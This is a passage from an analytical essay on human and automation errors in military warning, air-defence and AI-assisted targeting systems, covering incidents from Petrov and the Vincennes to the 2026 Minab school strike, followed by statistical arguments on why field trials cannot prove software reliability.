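The evidence for this incident is thinner than for the American ones because it comes mainly from interviews that Petrov and his former commander gave after the Cold War, not from a published inquiry. Many popular accounts claim that Petrov prevented a war, but this is uncertain. He could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have waited for the radars whatever he told them. His reasoning was also risky, since an attacker might fire a few missiles first to destroy an enemy's command posts. But like the American officers in 1980, he considered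 whether the warning made sense as an attack, and he decided that it did not.

### The crews who fired

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's automated air-defence system, Aegis, tracked the airliner. An operator picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft still on the ground, and the crew came to believe the airliner was an F-14 fighter.

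The ship shot down the airliner about seven minutes after take-off. In that time, the ship's equipment received the airliner's civilian code and showed the plane climbing, but some of the crew told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The airliner did not answer the crew's radio warnings, and the captain fired two missiles, killing everyone on the plane.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The system's recordings showed the airliner climbing, and the inquiry concluded that a crew under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. But the display made correct data easy for a frightened person to misread, because it gave altitude as a number and an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was rising or falling.

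Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 through a different combination of faults. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. They lacked some of the communications equipment needed to compare their picture with other units', and the Tornado's transponder did not identify it as friendly. They fired, and both of the Tornado's crew died. British investigators found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the software would probably have changed its classification if the crew had waited. On 2 April, Patriot missiles also killed the pilot of a US Navy jet after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* describes both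 cases and adds that the crew who shot down the Tornado had too little training.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that its batteries could not easily share information with the rest of the air-defence network. The board also criticised the way crews used the system. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had taught its operators to trust the software. That approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

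John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for many years, studied why the operators had trusted it so much. In his view, the Army had automated the work without thinking through what was left for people to do. The operators' main job became monitoring a machine that was usually right, a task people do poorly over long periods. The Army also assumed that automation reduced the need for expertise, so it gave crews routine drills when they needed practice in recognising unusual situations. Hawley concluded that a poorly prepared operator adds little protection, even with full authority to stop the weapon. His argument explains why a crew might accept a wrong label, but it does not show that a sceptical crew would have corrected it within a minute, since the transponder and the communications had also failed them.

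Iranian air defences made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020. Iran had just fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and expected a counterattack. When Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran, the operator of a mobile missile battery mistook it for an incoming threat. According to Iran's official report, soldiers had moved the battery and not realigned it, so it showed the airliner approaching from the wrong direction. The operator tried to contact his superiors, could not get through, and fired without permission. A senior Iranian commander claimed that the operator had ten seconds to decide. Two missiles hit the aircraft, killing everyone on board.

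Iran's government denied responsibility for three days, and it had reasons to blame a junior crew in its report. Canadian investigators found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack, but criticised it for keeping its airspace open to airliners while it expected a US attack. Closing the airspace would have protected the passengers no matter how badly the battery performed.

### Five minutes aboard the Gettysburg

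American investigators have published a much fuller account of a more recent error. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was helping to defend an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Hours after the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi targets, the Houthis retaliated with drones and missiles. The Gettysburg's crew believed all the American aircraft had landed. When two Navy jets approached the carrier, the crew classified them first as unknown, then as anti-ship missiles.

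Equipment problems left the crew little chance to discover the error. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data link through which ships and aircraft shared their positions was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know it. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the crew fired. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

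The Gettysburg fired at two jets within about a minute. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The ship's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of firing. The delay did not cause the first shot, but it shows that extra time helps little if people do not know what is happening.

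The inquiry called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", but did not blame the captain alone. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites the lack of joint training and sailors' failure to challenge a doubtful decision forcefully enough. A Navy officer told reporters that the fault in the identification equipment affected other ships too. The Navy fully understood the fault only after the Gettysburg had fired on its own side, and has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis.

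### Who shot down the F-15Es?

The United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, while Iran was attacking Kuwait with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the first statement from the American command for the region, said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot the jets down, which at first suggests another mistake by a missile battery.

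Within days, sources told Air &amp; Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was probably responsible, and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* quotes a former fighter pilot who called the event "perplexing", because a pilot who gets no friendly code is supposed to identify the other aircraft by sight. A video that seemed to show a close-range attack also circulated, but The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) cautioned that nobody had confirmed it was authentic.

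Some reports soon treated the theory as fact. In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated without qualification that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three aircraft. In June, three men whom Iranian state television presented as pilots claimed that their low-level raid on an American base had caused the confusion. Binnie (2026) reported their claim for the defence publisher Janes in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* and said the story of a single Kuwaiti fighter was uncorroborated.

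No inquiry has yet settled how three American F-15Es were lost to friendly fire. In September, Valduga (2026) noted in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that public information still did not fully explain the mistake. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, records the losses as friendly fire without naming who fired. In December, the Associated Press report *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) still attributed them to Kuwaiti air defences. It also covers the loss of an American F-16 on 4 December to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, a loss that is also under investigation.

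The official phrase and the press reports may both be right, since a fighter on patrol is part of a country's air defences. But the difference matters for drawing lessons about automation. The incident would be evidence about software and the people who rely on it if a battery mislabelled three jets, but about training, stress or intent if a pilot fired at aircraft close enough to recognise. The New Lines article used the incident to warn about AI but acknowledged that its cause might not come to light soon. Until the cause is known, the incident should not count as evidence for or against automated air defence.

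### Did the safeguards work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" during the nuclear alarms of June 1980, because people corrected the machine's error before anyone did anything irreversible. They did not consider starting the bombers' engines a step towards war, since sending the aircraft to attack would have needed many more decisions by senior leaders. Brown told Carter that the incidents had weakened his confidence in the computers, but that the human safeguards had worked well.

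The outcome partly supports this reading, since people rejected the false data in all three serious computer alarms, and for sensible reasons. They also learned from experience. NORAD launched ten fighters in November 1979 but none in June 1980, and later removed the flaws that had let test messages be mistaken for real warnings.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, draws a different lesson from the same events in his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents and attributes the near misses to deeper faults in the design of the command system. A false alarm that ended safely might have ended badly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been worse. Sagan also argues that military organisations are reluctant to learn such lessons. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view,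 they blame a cheap chip or a careless technician and take the lack of a disaster as proof that the system is safe.

Sagan's coincidence is more plausible than it sounds, because a real Soviet exercise had caused a threat assessment conference only 11 weeks before the June alarms. If the 69 possible threats of early 1980 had arrived at random, the chance of at least one arriving during a given 33-minute false alarm would have been about 0.9 per cent. The chance of such a coincidence happening at least once grows with repeated alarms over decades. In a crisis, exercises and false alarms might also both become more common.

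A short run of good outcomes also proves little. If each of the four threat assessment conferences had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster (another illustrative figure, probably far too high), the chance of coming through all four would still have been about two in three. The record is therefore consistent with either a very safe system or a moderately dangerous one that was lucky. The details of each incident are better evidence than the number of good outcomes, and some of them support Sagan. The six-second error in May did not lead to a repair in time to prevent the June alarms, and the first repair failed within days.

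Other details count against his bleaker claims about learning. The changes of 1980 went well beyond replacing a chip. Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite failure, in which stray data might confuse the command posts so much that they would mishandle a real attack. Brown feared that repeated false alarms might cause crews to ignore a genuine one. Making crews more sceptical lowers the risk that they act on a false alarm but raises the risk that they dismiss a real one, so a safe record on false alarms alone cannot show that the system was sound.

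### What separated the errors people caught from those that killed

In the American nuclear alarms, commanders could undo their first response. Starting a bomber's engines used some fuel and frightened the crew, but SAC could then have the engines switched off. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries had no similar reversible step once they had decided to treat an aircraft as a threat. Their first physical response was to launch a missile, which would arrive before anyone could correct the error.

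Even a reversible step can be dangerous if an opponent sees it. After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and respond with their own, starting a chain reaction. A Pentagon official would not rule this out and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were equally good. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already written to Carter after the November alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

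The nuclear crews also had evidence that did not depend on the faulty computer. Their satellites and radars worked normally while the computer reported missiles that did not exist, and officers at several command posts could check with one another. In the air-defence cases, the Tornado's transponder, the Patriot's communications and the Gettysburg's identification equipment all failed when the crews most needed another source of information. The Gettysburg's sailors took the lack of a friendly signal as evidence about the aircraft, when their own broken equipment was the cause.

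A crew's expectations seem to have mattered as much as independent evidence or extra time. The Vincennes crew misread correct data even though they had several minutes, compared with only one for the crew that attacked the British Tornado. The men on the Vincennes were already in a battle, the Iranian operator was waiting for American missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew had been under attack that night, so an approaching aircraft fitted what they feared. Petrov and the officers at NORAD were working in peacetime, and they thought an all-out attack without warning was unlikely from the start.

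This difference makes the comparison less reassuring about nuclear weapons. The errors that people caught happened in peacetime, and the ones that killed happened during fighting or when an attack seemed imminent, so we cannot separate the effect of better safeguards from that of calmer circumstances. The air-defence record also overrepresents disasters, because a crew that holds its fire rarely prompts a published inquiry. The closest test of nuclear warning under real tension is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when several false warnings occurred and nobody launched. But NORAD began linking its warning systems into a computer network only ten years later, so the crisis is weak evidence of how officers would treat a fast, automated warning during a war.

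## Did the pace of AI-assisted targeting cause errors in the 2026 Iran war?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, as O'Connor reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That morning, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab, and a preliminary American inquiry found US forces responsible. Haste probably contributed to the mistake, since commanders reportedly approved targets despite warnings that the intelligence was out of date. But the record that labelled the school as a military building was wrong years before the war, and no public evidence shows that AI introduced the error.

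### What Maven does

Maven, made by the American software company Palantir, brings satellite images, radar data, reports from human sources and other intelligence into one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that this turns hours or days of work into minutes. Maven can also suggest and rank targets, and help staff choose the munitions and work out the fuel for each attack. Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, scans and summarises documents for Maven.

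Most targets on the first day of a planned war come from a database rather than a live search. Specialist analysts choose the buildings and enter them years in advance. Planners then use Maven, sometimes with Claude, to draw up a target list and sort it by criteria such as distance or the probability of destroying the target. A former senior defence official described this process in a Guardian article, which Reader Supported News republished as *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The official added that once a building is in the database, it may go unreviewed until planners consider striking it.

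Accounts of what AI did on the first day differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Both accounts could be roughly right if the software mostly ranked buildings that people had listed long before, since a target that "AI selected" would then be an old entry that the software had moved up the list.

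### How long could anyone spend on each target?

The average time for checking a target depends on how many people do the work:

time per check = (reviewers × hours each works) / (targets × checks per target)

The military has not published its staffing for the first day. The New York Times reported that the two main intelligence agencies involved have "dozens, even hundreds" of analysts at the regional commands, but those analysts also have other work. The figures below are illustrative and are for 1,000 targets.

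| Reviewers | Hours each works | Checks per target | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 1 | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 24, over two days | 1 | 29 minutes |
| 100 | 12 | 1 | 72 minutes |
| 100 | 12 | 2 | 36 minutes |

The table has a two-day row because reviewers normally make a final check of planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti's sources.

Targets prepared in advance should need less new work. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 are familiar sites that take five minutes each to confirm. Twenty reviewers working 12 hours each would spend 75 of their 240 combined hours on these, leaving 99 minutes for each of the other 100 targets. That pace is manageable only if the records for the familiar sites are still correct. The school in Minab was on file as a familiar site, so it was the kind of target that a hurried reviewer would pass quickly.

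These deadlines were also more flexible than the ones air-defence crews face, because the United States and Israel chose the day of their attack, and buildings do not move. Planners could have held back doubtful sites for a day or two, although this would have given Iran time to empty them. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. More checking is feasible when the attacker sets the timetable.

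The pace fell after the first day. O'Connor reports a total of 13,000 targets after a month, an average of about 430 a day. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was on the same block as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of the base. A wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that the watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances were opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls were added. The Washington Post (2026) found that a play area was visible on Google Earth. The school also had a website, according to the title of The Business Standard's *Bombed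 Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report on the inquiry, describes the database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its record.

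The Decoder also cites a report that the military used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the images dated from about 2019, after the wall and the new entrances had appeared, and should have shown that the building had changed. Their age alone would not explain the mistake.

Several later checks could have caught the error. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) sent the building's record to CENTCOM with a code that marked it as military, and CENTCOM officers, who are supposed to check such information, used the record to set the coordinates. When a record is old, intelligence officers are also supposed to compare it with newer imagery from a sister agency. Target vetting, an optional procedure, tests the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether anyone began it.

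The targeting software displayed warnings that records needed rechecking. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike, as Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, a later CNN article.

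The attack on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports that the provincial governor said the school in Minab was hit an hour later. A teacher who survived put the first missile at about 11.16, according to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths. A second missile followed within a minute. The school had announced that it was closing, but many parents had half an hour or less to fetch their children before it was hit.

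Missiles also hit a clinic next to the school. NPR (2026) found that a wall had separated the clinic from the base only since about 2024, five years after the analyst's note. Connecting the analyst's tool to the database might have saved the school, but only regular rechecking could have corrected the clinic's record.

The best supported of several death counts is Airwars's list of names, which identifies at least 157 people, 123 of them children. A local prosecutor announced a final toll of 156 in April, down from an earlier official figure of 168. Some higher figures still circulate, including Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults and the figure of at least 175 dead in a July letter from American senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

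### Was it the software, the rush or the institution?

Former military officials told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame for missing the changes at a site that had probably been on American lists for years. They thought AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since software can compare satellite images or search the internet for a school at the address. Officials briefed on the inquiry in March also told The New York Times that new technology was probably not the cause.

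An older error, made without AI, supports them. In 1999 an American air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA, using outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners wrongly assumed the CIA had verified the site.

Still, the officials gave these opinions in March, before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings. Their claim that AI would have noticed the school is also conjecture. The military had Maven, and either nobody used it to compare the site with recent images or the comparison made no difference.

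Later press reports put more blame on AI. O'Connor summarises several that cite American officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and "an over-reliance on AI". The last claim is hard to assess because the Pentagon has not published its findings. It could mean that planners trusted a target because software had recommended it, or that software produced targets faster than staff could check them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, described the second problem to O'Connor, calling the time operators have to review each target "exceedingly small".

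Democratic senators and humanitarian groups have asked whether staff cuts contributed, according to Defense One (2026). The Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and later dismantled much of it. Cooper told Congress that nine of the ten people who did this work at CENTCOM had moved to other posts within a year, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. The programme called for maps of where civilians were, which might have shown the school.

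Officials interviewed by Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, thought the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. But people who had worked on it later told ProPublica that nobody could know whether a stronger team would have prevented the civilian casualties in Iran. The more cautious view is the better one for Minab, because commanders who bypassed the warnings in their own software might also have bypassed an adviser, although an adviser, unlike software, can argue back.

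In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that the debate over AI overlooks the main problem, which is the Pentagon's badly flawed process for choosing targets. She says the Pentagon could improve this process with methods it already has. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. She argues that AI makes such a process more dangerous because it lets people act on bad data faster and more often. Keeping a person in the loop doesn't solve this if that person tends to defer to the machine.

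Crootof's explanation covers both the stale record and the bypassed warnings, which the other explanations tend to treat separately. But it is so broad that almost any targeting error would fit it, so it is little help in judging how much the pace mattered.

Extra time alone might not have spared the school, since staff had reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting its record. But the software's warnings concerned this kind of fault, and CNN reported that commanders set them aside to save time. If that account is right, the rush removed the last good chance to find a mistake that people had made long before. The account relies on anonymous sources, and the full inquiry could lead to a different conclusion.

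The number of targets also matters, regardless of speed. Suppose, for illustration, that one target record in every 1,000 is wrong in a way that no check will catch. A campaign against 100 targets then has about a 10 per cent chance of hitting at least one wrong site. With 1,000 targets the chance is about 63 per cent, and a campaign against 13,000 would hit 13 wrong sites on average. Spreading the strikes over a year would not reduce that number unless staff used the time to correct the records. AI contributes to these errors if it lets a military strike more targets than it otherwise would, even if the software works perfectly.

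### How accurate is Maven?

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, according to Air Force Times.

These figures are at least two years old, and image-recognition software has improved since. They also combine missed targets with false identifications. Overlooking a missile launcher leaves it standing, but mistaking a bus for one may get the passengers killed.

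The figures also do not measure software and analysts working together, which is how the military uses Maven. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only about 6 per cent of objects (0.40 × 0.16). In practice, both would often be wrong about the same object, because the analyst sees the same blurred image and may also see the software's label.

None of this bears directly on Minab, where the mistake concerned who was using the building. Even a program that recognised every object perfectly would have correctly reported a building there.

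### Why a war is a poor test

Validating Maven would require finding out how often its users struck the wrong target, and wars produce little reliable evidence about that. A military may still feel that it has validated a system after using it in thousands of strikes, because combat tests things that a trial cannot, such as whether tired staff can work the software and whether it can handle the volume of data in a real war. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in Iran largely performed as programmed. That is verification rather than validation, since a system can perform as programmed and still direct missiles at a school.

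Evidence about what caused errors has been slow to arrive. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that American forces had signs almost immediately that the school's site had been struck. Analysts finished the first two stages of the standard damage assessment within a week. The third stage, in which the DIA usually examines all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July, according to Cohen. An American official told CNN that a separate inquiry by an officer from outside CENTCOM was meant to replace this stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. Even if that is true, CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned from interviews, at a time when commanders could have used it to avoid repeating the mistake.

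CENTCOM received the investigators' report in April, and in May Cooper promised to publish an unclassified version. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the findings would not be released before the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, nine months after the strike.

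The evidence is also selective. Minab drew attention because many children died and a video showed an American-made cruise missile hitting the base next door. If a missile destroys an empty warehouse that the database lists as a barracks, probably nobody will report an error, and the military may count the strike as a success.

The people who judge the results often have a stake in them. Airwars notes that the New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran, and that Cooper denied American munitions had hit any of them except the Minab school. He may be right, since Israel was also bombing Iran, but he commands the American forces involved. Analysts who reach unwelcome conclusions also take a risk. In 2025 a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director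 later lost his job.

The Pentagon has weakened its ability to count mistakes. Its inspector general found that it had stopped paying for the civilian-harm programme's data systems. According to Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, the Pentagon also scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a person or a machine makes the decision, the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

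For these reasons, nobody can work out an error rate from the number of targets struck. Investigators see only the errors that someone reports and confirms:

confirmed error rate = true error rate × share of errors confirmed

If investigators confirmed one mistake among the 13,000 targets, the confirmed error rate would be one in 13,000. If they confirm only one in every 50 mistakes, the true rate would be one in 260. The single confirmed mistake and the one-in-50 share are assumptions chosen for illustration, and the real share is unknown. An outside team could estimate the true rate by investigating a random sample of strikes, including those nobody complained about.

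Even a good estimate would apply mainly to wars like this one. Many of the early targets were probably fixed sites that analysts had listed in peacetime, so the first day tested the database at least as much as the software. Against an enemy that moves and camouflages its forces, Maven would have to find more targets itself, often in poor conditions like those in which it once correctly identified fewer than 30 per cent of objects.

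## Why can field trials not prove such a system reliable?

No number of successful field trials can prove that a system has no faults, though a single trial can reveal one. Successful trials only put an upper limit on how often the system is likely to fail, and showing that this limit is very low takes more trials than any military can run. The limit also holds only if the trials resemble the war, which is hard to arrange when an enemy will choose the conditions. The numbers in the calculations below are again illustrative assumptions unless a source is given.

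### Three divided by p

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the result of one trial has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. To rule out a failure probability of p or worse with 95 per cent confidence, testers need so many trials that a system this bad would pass them all no more than 5 per cent of the time:

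(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is about −3, and the bottom is about −p when p is small, so:

n ≈ 3 / p

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at one trial a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 7 months |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 57 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 574 years |

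If one of the trials fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p, or roughly 470 trials for a limit of 1 in 100. That assumes the testers don't repair the fault. Repairing it creates a different system, so strictly speaking they must start counting again.

Whether enough tests are feasible depends on the system's job. A short-range interceptor that missed one drone in 100 would be an excellent weapon, and a rich country could afford 300 shots to check it. It could not afford 300 shots with the large rockets used in national missile defence. A system that could start a war by mistake must fail far less often. If a government would accept one mistaken launch in 1,000 years, it would need 3,000 years of operation without one to be 95 per cent confident of meeting that standard. An aircraft maker could accumulate that much operating time by running 100 copies of a computer for 30 years, but a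 country usually has only one national warning network.

The formula is harsh in that it counts only successes and failures. Engineers learn more from each shot if they measure how far the interceptor passed from its target, and they can test the motor and the seeker separately, thousands of times. These methods work well for parts that wear out or vary by degrees. Software can fail with less warning, because a program can handle a million inputs correctly and get the next one completely wrong.

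### One in a billion

Civil aviation faced the same problem decades ago, when regulators began to require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for the most critical equipment. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated the testing needed to confirm such a figure. If a flight computer has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years for the first failure.

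The two NASA researchers also examined a popular shortcut, in which programmers repair each fault they find and then extrapolate from the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent to below 0.1 per cent as programmers removed the first six faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation standard, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

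The faster a system handles inputs, the longer it takes to test. A program that handles ten inputs a second must get 360,000 of them right in a ten-hour flight, so its allowed failure rate per input is tiny. If testers can run one test every tenth of a second, then by Butler and Finelli's figures, confirming the aviation standard would take 1.14 million years for a program with ten inputs a second, 32 years for one with an input every hour, and 16 months for one with an input every day. They warn that the shorter times are optimistic, because slow programs usually do more work on each input and someone must also check whether each answer is right. Even so, a faster system leaves its users less time to catch a mistake and gives its testers more decisions to cover.

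Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about the whole range of evidence, including tests, good engineering practice and backup designs. Each kind became less adequate as the reliability requirement grew stricter. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these still fell short of some real requirements, often by several powers of ten.

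Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) argues that the level of reliability testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can pay for. Other writers often credit the pair with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, but the paper rejects this reading. It also concedes that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests possible. Such tests still leave doubt about the test equipment and the "oracle", the rule or program that decides whether each answer was right. If the oracle shares the software's mistake, it will accept wrong answers, and even a million simulated passes will mean little.

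### When the backup makes the same mistake

Engineers usually make a reliable system out of less reliable parts by adding backups. For software, separate teams write several versions of a program, and the system uses the answer most versions give. Suppose three versions each make one error in a million runs, and the system runs once a second for an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong majority during that hour is only about 1 in 100 million. If the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100.

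Programmers tend to make the same mistakes, because some inputs are difficult for everyone. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. The programs were fairly unreliable, failing on average on about seven in 10,000 inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how often much better programs share faults.

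No feasible experiment could show that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could watch for a century, see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

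This matters for the independent checks that make nuclear warnings more credible. In the earlier illustration, confirmation from a second sensor that wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 100 raised the chance that an attack was real from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. If a shared weakness made the second sensor confirm half of all false alarms, the chance would rise only to 2 per cent. AI systems that check one another may have such a weakness, because many use the same few underlying models. Richard and colleagues recommend buying from a variety of suppliers for this reason.

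### The enemy chooses the conditions

The 3/p rule assumes that testers draw each trial at random from the conditions the system will meet in use. In war, an enemy looks for the conditions in which the system does worst. Suppose an air-defence battery always works except against one unusual pattern of jamming, which would turn up by chance in one engagement in 1,000. Testers who ran 300 random trials would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failures. An enemy who discovered the pattern could use it in every attack, raising the failure rate from 0.1 per cent to 100 per cent without any change to the battery.

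Real trials are also less independent than the formula requires. A test range has its own weather and terrain, and its crews tend to fly the same few target drones. If 300 trials consist of 30 batches of ten, and all ten trials in a batch always have the same result, the 300 trials provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones. That is enough to rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 10, but not 1 in 100.

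Earlier trial results also become weaker evidence when the software changes. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army modified the Patriot air-defence system's software six times, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). A correction to one display may leave almost all earlier results valid, but somebody has to justify that conclusion after each change, and they can be wrong. Knight Capital's losses, for example, began with a badly installed update.

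Field trials also can't reproduce a real war. A large exercise can include jamming, tired crews and dozens of drones, but not hundreds of missiles arriving while real bombs destroy the radars, the power supply and some of the commanders. There have been no realistic trials of a general nuclear war and there never will be, so there is no data to put into the formula. Simulations can fill part of the gap, but only by assuming how the enemy and the equipment would behave.

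Militaries have not always run the trials they could have. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems*, a review from the early 1990s, found that American defence programmes had sometimes tested software against inaccurate models or skipped tests of the complete system. One troubled programme it cited, the upgrade of NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain headquarters, was running eight years late.

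### A clock that ran for 100 hours

The Patriot failure at Dhahran on 25 February 1991 shows how an untested condition can defeat a system that otherwise works well. Engineers had designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and expected it to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place, ran for days and faced Scud missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

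When Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the software predicted where the object should appear next and searched only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the time. The computer counted time in tenths of a second as a whole number and then converted the count to a decimal value, using registers that held only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost a little precision. The error came to about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth of a second that the computer had been running. It grew until somebody restarted the machine. GAO gives the effect on the range gate:

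| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

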